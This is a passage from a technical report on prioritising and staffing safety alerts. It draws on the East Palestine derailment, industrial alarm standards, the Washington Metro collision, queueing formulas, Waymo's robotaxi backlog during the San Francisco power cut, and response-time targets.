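| Warm bearing | 170 to 200°F above the air | Desk | Stop and inspect |
| Differential | At least 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle | Desk | Stop and inspect |
| Code 853 | Several detectors show a bearing trending hot | Desk | Inspect, talk to the crew, e-mail the operations centre |
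| Code 953 | A single jump in temperature | Desk | Monitor, talk to the crew, e-mail the operations centre |

At 7:47 pm the detector at Sebring measured one bearing on the 23rd car at 38°F above the air temperature. At 8:13 pm, about 11 miles further on, the Salem detector at milepost 69.01 measured the same bearing at 103°F. The system sent the desk a code 953 alert.

One analyst, working a 12-hour shift from home, was covering Norfolk Southern's whole network. He told FRA that his attention was split between three absolute alerts on other trains, and he did not notice the alert from Salem. He also told the NTSB that, under the procedure, he would only have kept monitoring the bearing.

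The train ran on for another 39 minutes. At 8:52 pm the East Palestine detector, 19 miles past Salem, measured the bearing at 253°F above the air temperature and produced an absolute alert, which the crew heard by radio 34 seconds after the bearing passed. The engineer, already slowing for a red signal, braked harder. Within about a minute the bearing failed and 38 cars derailed, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials. Three of the tank cars broke open, a fire spread, and about 2,000 people had to leave their homes.

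The analyst was working on the highest class of alert, but the crews of those three trains should already have received their alerts by radio, with an instruction to stop. Nobody outside the desk knew about the bearing at Salem. An alert's priority should depend on how much harm delaying its review could do, which can be small even for a grave hazard if someone else is already acting on it. Norfolk Southern ranked its alerts by how hot the bearing was. Ranking them by what the analyst could add might have put the Salem alert higher, although he may well have had urgent work to do on the other three, such as arranging where to leave a defective car.

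The triggers FRA describes also depend on temperature alone. A 65°F jump counted the same on a train of empty hoppers as on one carrying vinyl chloride, a flammable gas. The railroad knew what the train was carrying, so it could have included severity in the ranking without new sensors.

### Separating the causes

A busy analyst missed a message, but several other things also had to go wrong for the derailment to happen. Even an analyst with no other work could not have overcome some of them.

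The reading from Salem was misleadingly low. A nearby security camera filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as it passed the detector. The detector read 103°F above the air temperature, which was about 10°F that night, so the surface it measured was only about 113°F. FRA found that the detectors had been calibrated on time and were working as designed, but NTSB (2024) listed trackside monitoring's failure to diagnose the bearing in time among the accident's safety issues. A detector that works as designed can still give a misleadingly low reading because the outside of a bearing may be much cooler than the parts grinding together inside it.

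That reading was too low to meet the stop-and-inspect thresholds. It was 67°F below the warm-bearing threshold. If the bearing at the other end of the axle was running normally, the difference between the two was roughly 80°F, well below the 115°F needed for a differential alert.

Code 953 did not require an inspection. The procedures set no time limit for the analyst's other duties in responding to it, and did not send an unanswered alert to anyone else. FRA's account and the analyst's differ on what he should have done if he had seen the message. FRA lists talking to the crew among his duties, while he described only monitoring. PBS's *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* supports his account, reporting that the railroad's rules would have led to no action after one elevated reading. A call might have prompted the crew to stop and inspect the train, but no rule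 required them to. FRA thinks such a rule might have led them to the failing bearing before the derailment.

Detector spacing mattered because the system's stronger alerts required a hotter reading or further evidence of a trend, and the next reading came 19 miles later. Norfolk Southern's detectors were 14 miles apart on average. If the bearing had heated steadily between Salem and East Palestine, a detector at the halfway point would have measured about 178°F above air temperature, enough for a stop-and-inspect alert roughly 20 minutes before the derailment. Bearings probably heat faster as they near failure, so the halfway figure may have been lower. Even 140°F would have been enough for a differential alert if the opposite bearing was normal, but that alert would have gone only to the desk, where the same analyst was busy.

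Staffing is the cause people remember, partly because PBS reports that the analyst had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and would run to get his lunch. A second person would probably have seen the Salem alert, but whether that would have stopped the train depends on the procedure, so more staff alone would have been a weak remedy. A mandatory inspection after such a jump, with an automatic message to the crew, looks like the strongest single change, because it would have worked with the detectors and staff Norfolk Southern already had.

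### What has changed since

Norfolk Southern later put two people on the desk and was trying to add a third, according to PBS's 2024 report on the NTSB's findings. In an assessment published in August 2023, FRA raised concerns about the railroad's use of the detectors and recommended more resilient procedures for monitoring and responding to what they found (FRA, 2024).

The Federal Railroad Administration does not regulate trackside bearing detectors, so the six large freight railroads can choose their own alarm temperatures. A bearing hot enough to stop a train on one network might not trigger an alarm on another. Soon after the derailment, William Keppen, a retired locomotive engineer and union official, asked whether regulation should set the threshold and whether a rapid temperature rise between two nearby detectors should require an inspection (Keppen, in *The 65-Degree Question*).

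The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, has since lowered the railroads' common threshold for taking a car out of service. From July 2025, a car must come out of service at a reading of 170°F, down from 200°F, if the bearing is confirmed to be hotter than others (AAR's *East Palestine Fact Sheet* (2026)). This should catch some overheating bearings earlier, but it would have made no difference at Salem, where the reading was far below either figure. AAR says the new limit is also meant to avoid too many false positives. A threshold low enough to catch the Salem reading by temperature alone would probably stop a great many healthy trains.

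Federal action has been slower. The NTSB called for federal standards on trackside detectors. In July 2024 FRA instead issued a draft advisory encouraging railroads to collect, analyse and respond to detector data (Stephens, 2024, *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data*). Two years after the derailment, the NTSB still listed its recommendations from the accident on fire-resistant hazard placards and locomotive cab recorders as open.

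FRA's wider record gives little reason to expect it to act quickly. It had fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from the NTSB between 2015 and 2024, according to a University of Maryland Howard Center analysis published in The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. In 2026 Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said FRA had yet to implement 95 recommendations and that the board had judged FRA's response to 40% of them unacceptable. FRA replied that it had returned 44 with comments and was waiting for the NTSB, and that it hoped to send the rest within about a month (Mass Transit's *IL: National Transportation Safety Board launches rail safety campaign*). These totals cover every kind of railway hazard.

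Congress may act first. On 21 May 2026 a House committee approved a transport bill that would require large railroads to use better detection technology and add sensors near populated areas, according to The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle*, a newsletter article that favours the measure. The bill still needed to pass the full House and Senate, and the railroads' association opposed the new requirements.

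### What industrial alarm standards recommend

Refineries and chemical plants were dealing with too many alerts decades ago. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. Three documents now guide practice in these industries: EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by an association of plant operators; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, the international standard that followed ISA-18.2. None of them was written for railways or roads, but they address the same problem of a person with limited time to work through a list of warnings.

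ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 reserve the word "alarm" for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. The code 953 alert probably would not have qualified, because it had no time limit and, as the analyst understood it, required no response beyond watching. An engineer following the standards would have had to give the alert a specific action and a deadline, or remove it from the alarm list.

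Industrial plants prioritize alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. Probability matters less than it does in the cμ rule, presumably because a plant alarm usually reports a measured pressure or level rather than a model's estimate. When a detector's scores are uncertain, its alerts need to be ranked by probability as well as severity and time available.

The guidance also suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. These shares stop designers from marking everything as urgent, which would make the label useless for choosing what to open first. They are a check on the design of the whole system, so a control room that gets many dangerous alerts in one night shouldn't downgrade any of them to keep the high class at 5%.

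The usual benchmark for one operator is an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and the most a person can manage over a long period is two every ten minutes. The motorway alerts described earlier are at that limit, with one every five minutes for 100 kilometres of carriageway. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, and operators should spend less than about 1% of their time in one.

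Norfolk Southern's desk could fail at alarm rates far below an alarm flood. At one alarm every ten minutes, a 12-hour shift brings 72, of which three or four would be high priority under the 5% guideline. The analyst was dealing with three alerts at once. Each could involve a train, a crew and a dispatcher, so even a few could take up all his attention. Alarm counts are a poor measure of workload when one alert can occupy a person for half an hour.

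### Alarms that staff stopped believing

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. In its 2010 report, the NTSB attributed the collision to the failure of a track circuit, the electrical equipment that detects whether a train is on a section of line. The circuit did not detect the stopped train, so the automatic control system treated the track as clear and let the following train approach at speed.

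The control centre's computer compared each track circuit with its neighbours and raised an alarm if the circuit kept showing empty track when a train must have passed, or kept showing a train when there was none. The NTSB found that thousands of these alarms came in each week and that staff routinely acknowledged them without following up.

The alert from Salem went unopened because other alerts ranked above it. In Washington, staff cleared the alarms from the list, which can be harder for a manager to spot because a cleared alarm looks like finished work. A count of alarms acknowledged on time would have looked excellent. It is more useful to record how many alarms led to an inspection and what the inspectors found.

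The two kinds of circuit alarm also deserved very different priorities. A circuit that wrongly reports a train causes delays because the control system holds other trains back, but one that wrongly reports empty track can leave the system unable to detect a train. Ranking by severity would have put every alarm about track wrongly reported as empty above every alarm of the other kind, even though most of them may have been brief glitches.

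### Grouping duplicates

Many alerts in a long list are repeats. A faulty track circuit can trigger an alarm each time a train passes, and a car stopped in view of two radar units can appear twice. Software can group alerts that concern the same object or place within a set period, then show the reviewer one entry with a count, the time of the first alert and the latest reading. In Washington, staff had learned to ignore the alarms because they were so repetitive. Grouping by circuit could have turned thousands of alarms into a list of suspect circuits, with the worst at the top, so that repeated alarms counted as evidence of a fault.

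Grouping alerts can hide a second hazard or a worsening one. Two cars stopped 30 metres apart may be two hazards, and a reviewer who sees one entry could send help to only one of them. If a reviewer has already looked at a bearing at 103°F and the next reading is 180°F, the new alert must not be hidden in an entry marked as dealt with. The group should take the priority of its most serious alert and return to the top of the list when that priority rises. Industrial standards apply a similar precaution to "shelving", which lets an operator temporarily silence a nuisance alarm, with controls to bring it back.

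### Trend alerts

A trend alert combines readings that would each look harmless alone. The bearing on train 32N passed nine detectors between LaCarne and Sebring, and its readings ranged from 21 to 44°F above air temperature. The largest rise from one detector to the next was 16°F. At Salem, the reading rose 65°F from the previous detector, four times as much. That rise made the Salem reading unusual, even though it was below every stop-and-inspect threshold.

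A simple projection would have made the danger clearer. The bearing had warmed by about 6°F per mile since Sebring. At that rate, it would gain another 115°F over the 19 miles to the next detector and reach about 218°F above the air temperature, past the limit for an absolute alert. (It actually reached 253°F.) A rule could require the train to stop if the projected reading at the next detector exceeded that limit. The same temperature rise would then rightly rank higher on a stretch with widely spaced detectors.

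This is easy to say with hindsight. Two readings are weak evidence of a trend, and some bearings presumably jump by 65°F and then cool. A railroad would have to test such a rule on past readings, including those from the many bearings that never failed, to know how many trains it would stop needlessly.

Acting on trends already appears to have been worthwhile at Norfolk Southern, based on the railroad's own figures for 2022. Railway Age obtained the figures and printed them with Keppen's article, without stating where they came from. Trend analysis at the desk led to 876 train stops before any alarm went off, compared with 618 stops triggered by detector alarms. The trend stops led to the removal of 158 cars (18 per 100 stops), and the alarm stops led to the removal of 84 cars with overheated bearings (14 per 100). In another 308 cases, inspectors found nothing wrong after a trend stop.

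The comparison slightly favors trend analysis, because an analyst had already chosen which trends to act on, while the alarms stopped trains automatically. Even so, the desk found more bad cars through its second-priority alerts than the detectors found through its first-priority ones. The desk found those cars only when an analyst had time to look at the alerts.

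## Queues, staffing and surges

Whether a reviewer gets to an alert in time depends on how many alerts arrive, how long each one takes to review and how many people share the work. Planners can use queueing theory to estimate the waiting time from these three numbers.

### How long an alert waits

The average number of reviewers busy at once, a, is the number of alerts per second multiplied by the average review time in seconds. With c reviewers, each is busy for a share a/c of the time, which is called utilisation. If a reaches c, the queue keeps growing.

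If 60 alerts arrive an hour and each takes 50 seconds to review, the figure from English motorway control rooms, then a is 60 × 50 / 3,600, or 0.83. A single reviewer would be busy 83% of the time and have ten minutes to spare in every hour. But alerts bunch up by chance, and a reviewer can't use a quiet spell to answer alerts that haven't arrived yet.

The Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, gives the chance C that a new alert finds every reviewer busy:

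C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)

The chance of waiting longer than t seconds, when a review takes s seconds on average, is then

C × e^(−(c − a) × t / s)

With two reviewers, X is 0.595 and C is 0.595 / (1 + 0.833 + 0.595), or about 0.25. The chance of waiting more than 20 seconds is 0.25 × e^(−0.467), or about 15%.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Alerts that wait at all | Alerts that wait over 20 seconds | Average wait |
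|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 78% | 250 seconds |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 15% | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 28% | 6% | 2.4% | 1 second |

The second reviewer cuts the average wait from 250 seconds to 11, but leaves each reviewer idle for more than half the shift. A manager who looks only at utilisation will see that as waste. With a single reviewer, though, there is almost no margin. If alerts rise by 10%, to 66 an hour, the average wait more than doubles to 550 seconds.

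Larger teams can safely be busy for more of their time. Three people sharing 180 alerts an hour are also busy 83% of the time, yet their average wait is about 70 seconds. The shorter wait is a reason to use one shared queue instead of several separate desks, provided everyone can handle every kind of alert.

### When the alerts share a cause

Suppose alerts jump to 180 an hour while only two reviewers are on duty. Together they clear 144 an hour, so the backlog grows by 36 an hour. After one hour, a new alert has 36 others ahead of it and waits about 15 minutes. If the rate then drops back to 60 an hour, the reviewers need another 26 minutes to empty the queue.

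Erlang C applies only when reviewers can keep up with alerts, so it can't describe an hour when they fall behind. It assumes that alerts arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. It also assumes that reviewers take alerts in order of arrival and that no alert leaves the queue before someone reviews it.

The assumption most likely to fail in safety work is that alerts arrive independently. Fog, a software fault or a power cut can set off many detectors at once. Suppose the original 60 alerts an hour arrive in groups of six, one group every six minutes, and each review takes exactly 50 seconds. Two reviewers open the first two alerts of each group immediately, the next two after 50 seconds and the last two after 100. Two thirds of the alerts wait more than 20 seconds, compared with 15% in the table, even though the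 hourly total and the utilisation are the same.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 robotaxis spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

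Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the vehicle waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days and found that they worked in smaller outages. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

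According to Waymo, the vehicles had no notable trouble in the first hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some vehicles waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. It had begun returning some at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power.

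The city's evidence comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed for the police, fire and emergency management departments. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stationary Waymo vehicle blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, presumably because the cars still had to get off the streets.

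The surge also overwhelmed a second queue, Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold about a vehicle blocking a crew on its way to a fire. Dispatchers had little time to spare because the outage had brought them about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day.

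Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that it is not always possible to tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. The count does not show how long each stop lasted or where it happened, which the city wants to know for emergency planning.

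The 7,000 crossings don't seem like enough work to cause a backlog. If each had needed a 50-second check, the total would have been about 97 hours of work. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later, and that many could have finished it in under an hour and a half. So the requests probably came close together, took longer than usual, or went to a small group of agents who were free and qualified to answer them. Requests from vehicles that never crossed would have added to the load. Waymo's filing doesn't include the number of requests or the waiting times.

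Lost connections may also have contributed, since Axios reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks. But Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, and the large share of vehicles that eventually drove on suggests most connections held or came back.

### A failure of management?

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies driverless vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, Fortune reported. In his view, the company could not help so many robotaxis at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

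In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculates that driverless-vehicle companies may be poor at sorting, queuing and reassigning requests when there are too many, which would make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car waiting for an answer can hold up another car, which then needs help too, so requests arrive faster as the wait gets longer. The Erlang formula doesn't account for this. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may also be answering a car that can't move until someone frees the one in front of it.

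Waymo argues that the outage was a novel challenge, that its vehicles recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and that the regulator need not make new rules because of it. This argument has some merit, as few companies could staff for every conceivable disaster. But Waymo concedes that it had set up its confirmation checks for an early, smaller deployment and needed to adapt them to its current scale. The hotline had also failed before. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response, and the problem was resolved only after the mayor texted Waymo. Koopman's reading fits this evidence better than the claim of novelty, although the right moment to suspend a service is easier to identify in hindsight.

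Waymo has since added an internal alarm that sounds when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context so they send fewer requests. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, the company apologised at a hearing in March 2026 and agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled vehicles. The city's supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED also reported that one of them later sent a letter of inquiry about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July.

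### What companies disclose about staffing

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how they staff remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate staff utilisation or waiting times.

The table combines the companies' letters with figures Markey's staff obtained in later correspondence. Signal delay is the time data takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

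| Company | Where the staff work | Shift | Signal delay, one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | 12 hours | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 7¾ hours | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Not given | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Austin; Palo Alto, California | 7½ hours of active work | Not given |
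| Waymo | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | About 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | Several US centres | Not given | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but it has published that about 70 agents are on duty at any time and that its fleet has 3,000 vehicles, which is roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents only answer requests, so this can work well as long as the vehicles need help at different times. If a tenth of the fleet sent a request at the same moment, each agent would have about four to handle. Fewer agents would share the harder requests, because Waymo's software matches each request to someone certified for that kind of task and a US-based team handles collisions and contact with the police.

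Markey asked how long it takes for a person to start work on a vehicle's request. The companies that gave figures mostly reported signal delay, which leaves out any time in the queue. Waymo's Ryan McNamara gave an average for the whole exchange, including the agent's review, but only as "a matter of seconds", and he gave no worst case. One evening of long waits can leave such an average almost unchanged, since it is a small part of a year.

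The report from Markey's office complains that nobody knows how often vehicles need help. This seems to me much more important than its other concern, that signals take a tenth of a second longer to reach Waymo's overseas staff. That delay could be dangerous if someone were steering a car remotely, but it is trivial for a vehicle waiting at a dark junction when the queue for help lasts minutes.

McNamara writes that Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, together with projected trips and mileage. Such forecasts should work for a Friday rush hour, but they are little help in predicting a surge caused by a substation fire. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, the company brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Having fewer robotaxis available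 slows the arrival of new requests, though cars already carrying passengers can still send them.

### Referring fewer cases when the queue is long

The two-threshold rule assigned the same fixed loss to every review. In a queue, each review also delays the alerts behind it, and that delay can cause a far greater loss than the use of the reviewer's time.

In the surge described above, two reviewers face 180 alerts an hour. Reviewing the first alert takes one person 50 seconds and delays each later alert by about 25 seconds until the queue is empty, some 86 minutes later. About 206 alerts arrive in that period, so this one review adds 86 minutes to their combined wait. In an ordinary hour with 60 alerts, one more review adds only about 25 seconds to the combined wait of all other alerts.

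Congestion-aware referral accounts for this by sending a case to a person only if the expected gain from review exceeds the combined cost of the reviewer's time and the delay to other cases. Suppose, as before, that a missed hazard costs 10,000 units and a review costs 2, and that each minute an alert waits costs 1 unit on average. With a perfect reviewer, the lower threshold is about 0.00024 in the ordinary hour. At the start of the surge, it is (2 + 86) / 10,000, or 0.0088, more than 35 times higher.

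Knowing how long a surge will last is the hard part, and the system rarely does. Lykouris and Weng avoid forecasting by using the current queue as a guide. In their model of content moderation, posts of different types arrive one after another. The software sees only a post's type, while a reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is. If nobody reviews a post, the software keeps it up or takes it down, whichever has the lower expected loss. Call that remaining loss r per period, and let the post matter for ℓ periods. If q posts of the same type are already waiting, the rule is to send the new one to a reviewer when

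weight × r × ℓ > q

where the weight sets how much avoiding mistakes matters compared with avoiding delay. When a reviewer is free, the software picks a post from the type with the most posts waiting, after adjusting for how long that type takes to review.

Lykouris and Weng define regret as the gap between the average loss under this rule and that of a benchmark with the same limited staff. If a platform relies on software alone, or sends everything to people, regret can grow in proportion to the longest time that a post matters. With their rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so a hundredfold increase in the time raises the upper limit on regret tenfold. No deterministic rule can improve on that square-root growth. The result holds when arrivals and staffing vary over time, so it is more relevant to a surge than Erlang C.

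Because there are too many types of post to keep a queue for each, their software also pools types that take about the same time to review and measures congestion for the whole group. A control room could similarly pool quick camera checks and keep them separate from alerts that need a half-hour phone call.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can answer a question itself or pass it to a busy expert. Let h be the chance that the model's answer is right at a given level of confidence, e the cost of a wrong answer and b the number of questions already waiting. The best policy passes the question on when

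e × (1 − h) > M(b)

M(b) is the cost of the expert's work plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue. It is infinite when the queue is full. The threshold therefore changes with the backlog and the time remaining.

The system doesn't know h at first. As in content moderation, it learns only from the cases that people review, so a few lucky early answers could permanently hide a weakness. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of h, which sends more questions to experts until enough evidence comes in. The loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if every confidence level lies clearly on one side of the threshold, and roughly with the square root of that number in the worst case. They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions. Taking account of the queue made a large difference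 when the experts were slow, but none when they finished each question before the next one came.

The principle that a long queue should make the system more selective applies reasonably well to transport, but the guarantees apply less well. Both models assume that reviewers are always right. Saketos and colleagues also assume that each new question is independent of the last, which isn't true during a power cut. The guarantees cover expected or average losses over a long run, so a method could meet them and still do very badly on one night. Late review can still get a harmful post taken down from a platform, but it can't undo a collision.

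The machine also needs an acceptable fallback when no reviewer is available. At the dark signals in San Francisco, Waymo's vehicles waited for an answer, so demand for reviewers could not fall as the backlog grew. Yet McNamara writes that the software sometimes contacts an agent as an extra safeguard, even when it could confidently proceed. These requests do little harm on a quiet day. In a surge they delay help for vehicles that really are stuck, so the software could sensibly stop sending them until agents are free. This would be safe only if the software's confidence remains reliable in a blackout.

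### Getting through a surge

Reserve staff are the obvious remedy for surges. With two reviewers and 60 alerts an hour, 15% of alerts wait over 20 seconds. At 180 alerts an hour, the share is 18% with four reviewers and 5% with five. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, has called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Koopman both want extra permit conditions for fleets above a certain size. SFMTA also asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city.

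How soon the reserves start work matters about as much as how many there are. If two extra reviewers join half an hour into the surge, 18 alerts are already waiting, and a new one would wait 7½ minutes without their help. The four reviewers together clear the backlog in about ten minutes. On-call staff who need an hour to reach a desk would face twice the backlog. An early warning like Waymo's new alarm is therefore worth having even if it is used only to call in staff.

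Dropping low-value alerts reduces the reviewers' load immediately. Dropping a fifth of the 180 alerts an hour would leave 144, exactly what two reviewers can clear, but with no slack, a queue would still build up when alerts happened to arrive close together. Dropping a third would keep the average wait just under two minutes. However, some of the dropped alerts may be real hazards. Whoever runs the desk should decide in advance which classes of alert to drop first, and keep a record of the dropped alerts so that someone can check them after the surge.

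It helps to avoid unnecessary reviews from the start of a surge, because the first one delays the most people. An alert added to the queue at the beginning of the busy hour increases the combined waiting time for all alerts by about 86 minutes, compared with about 26 minutes for one added at the end. The same reasoning supports Koopman's argument for suspending a robotaxi service early, since each car still on the road may send several more requests.

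One decision can sometimes answer many alerts that share a cause, even when they concern different objects. If 500 vehicles each send an alert about a dark traffic signal during a power cut, reviewing them separately at 50 seconds each takes almost seven hours of work. One person who confirms the power cut can settle why the signals are dark for all 500 vehicles. That doesn't establish whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb, so each vehicle's software still has to check that the junction is clear.

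A shared decision also spreads any mistake to every car it covers. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time, 500 separate reviews give about ten wrong answers scattered across the city. A single decision for all 500 cars has a 2% chance of being wrong for every one of them. The average number of errors is the same, but 500 cars making the same error at once could be much worse than ten making it separately. A second person should therefore check any shared decision, which adds less than a minute. The decision should also expire after a set time unless someone renews it, because power returns street by street and a vehicle should not keep treating a working red light as dead.

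## Response-time targets and the action taken when nobody answers

Queueing theory predicts how long an alert will wait, but how long it can safely wait depends on the hazard. For a train approaching an obstacle, the safe wait depends on the train's speed, its brakes and its distance from the obstacle.

### Working back from the hazard

A response-time target is a stated share of alerts that reviewers must decide within a stated time, such as 95% within 30 seconds. To find the time, start from the moment when it becomes too late to prevent the harm and work backwards:

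time for queue and review = time until harm can no longer be prevented − detection time − time to carry out the action − margin

Suppose a tree falls across a railway line 2,500 metres ahead of a train travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. If the brakes slow the train by 0.7 m/s², it needs v²/2a, or about 550 metres, to stop. The driver must begin braking within the first 1,950 metres, which the train covers in about 70 seconds. If it takes 10 seconds to detect the tree and 20 for a message to reach the driver and the driver to react, 40 seconds remain for the alert to wait in the queue and for a person to review it, with no margin for wet rails or a poor radio link.

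A review that averages 50 seconds, as in English motorway control rooms, cannot be the safeguard here. If review times follow the exponential distribution that the queueing formula assumes, 45% of reviews take longer than 40 seconds. Those decisions would come too late even if a reviewer opened every alert immediately, so hiring more people would not solve the problem. The average would have to fall to about 13 seconds for 95% of reviews to finish in time.

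The time left also depends heavily on the train's speed. This table keeps the other figures the same.

| Speed | Latest time to begin braking | Time left for queue and review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 138 seconds | 108 seconds |
| 100 km/h | 70 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 43 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 160 km/h | 25 seconds | None |

At 160 km/h the message would reach the driver too late even if nobody reviewed the alert.

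Engineers who protect refineries and chemical plants use a closely related quantity, the process safety time. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in these industries, defines it as the period between a failure and the dangerous event that would follow if the protection did nothing. For the train at 100 km/h it is 90 seconds, the time the train would take to reach the tree without braking. Braking has to start 20 seconds before the end of that period, which gives the 70 seconds above. A manager could lengthen the process safety time by running the train more slowly, but not by adopting a looser response-time target.

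Some hazards leave far more time. About 40 minutes passed between the Salem detector's alert and the derailment at East Palestine. If contacting the crew and stopping the train took ten minutes, the desk had about half an hour to make a decision that could have prevented the accident. Nobody could have known on the night how much time there was, and a railroad would have to base its target on the fastest bearing failures in its records. But a target of a few minutes looks achievable for a desk with a second analyst, and would have given the railroad a reason to track unopened alerts.

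A car stopped in a live lane could be hit within a second or not for an hour, so there is no fixed deadline and the planner has to choose an acceptable risk. If the chance of a collision is 1% a minute (an invented figure), keeping the total below 1% means warning drivers within a minute. If detection takes 20 seconds and setting a signal takes 10, reviewers have 30 seconds. At 2% a minute, drivers would need the warning within 30 seconds, which leaves no time for review.

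### Why averages mislead

Atlanta's emergency call centre cut its average answer time from more than 24 seconds in 2023 to just over 10 seconds two years later, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards*. It still missed the national standard of answering 90% of calls within 15 seconds. A centre can average 10 seconds and still miss that standard, because many quick answers can offset some very slow ones in the average.

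The same thing could happen with the train. If reviewers decide 90 alerts in 5 seconds each and another 10 in five minutes each, the average is 34.5 seconds. That is within the 40 seconds available, but one decision in ten comes more than four minutes too late. These reviewers would miss a percentile target, such as 95% within 40 seconds.

Percentile targets can also hide failures when they cover a long period. Suppose a desk normally receives 60 alerts an hour, or 43,200 in a 30-day month. If a three-hour surge brings 180 alerts an hour and all 540 decisions are late, only about 1.2% of the month's decisions are late. The desk would easily meet a 95% target, even if a disaster happened during those three hours. Reporting daily figures and the longest single wait would reveal the delays.

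A target that covers all alerts can also be met when many decisions on real hazards are late. The imaginary detector from earlier produces 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are real hazards. A 95% target lets reviewers decide 54 of the alerts late. All 54 could be real, so the desk could meet its target while deciding 57% of the real hazards late. This is an extreme case, but real hazards may well take longer to review than obvious false alerts. Managers should calculate the percentile separately for alerts that turned out to be real.

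### What published targets measure

American emergency call centres work to a standard from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), reproduced in Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. Centres must answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and should answer 95% within 20 seconds. They judge their performance over a full month, although local authorities may also check it weekly or daily.

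One version of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) standard called for centres to answer 95% of emergency calls within 15 seconds and 99% within 40, Fraizer reports in a dispatchers' journal. The 99% target is useful because it also limits delays on slower calls. The standard also covers call processing, which means questioning the caller and sending help. A fire station study for the City of Marlborough, Massachusetts, cites a call-processing benchmark of under 64 seconds for 90% of calls.

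California's emergency-response rules for driverless vehicles took effect on 1 July 2026. Section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code requires companies to run a telephone line for emergency officials and answer calls within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a vehicle must also be able to reach a remote operator through the vehicle's voice device within 30 seconds. If officials send a message telling vehicles to leave or avoid an area, the company has two minutes to relay the instruction to its fleet.

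| Target | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| NENA: 90% in 15 seconds, ideally 95% in 20 | Call reaches the centre | Caller and call-taker can speak |
| NFPA processing, older benchmark: 90% in under 64 seconds | Dispatcher answers | Dispatcher alerts the crew and gives the details |
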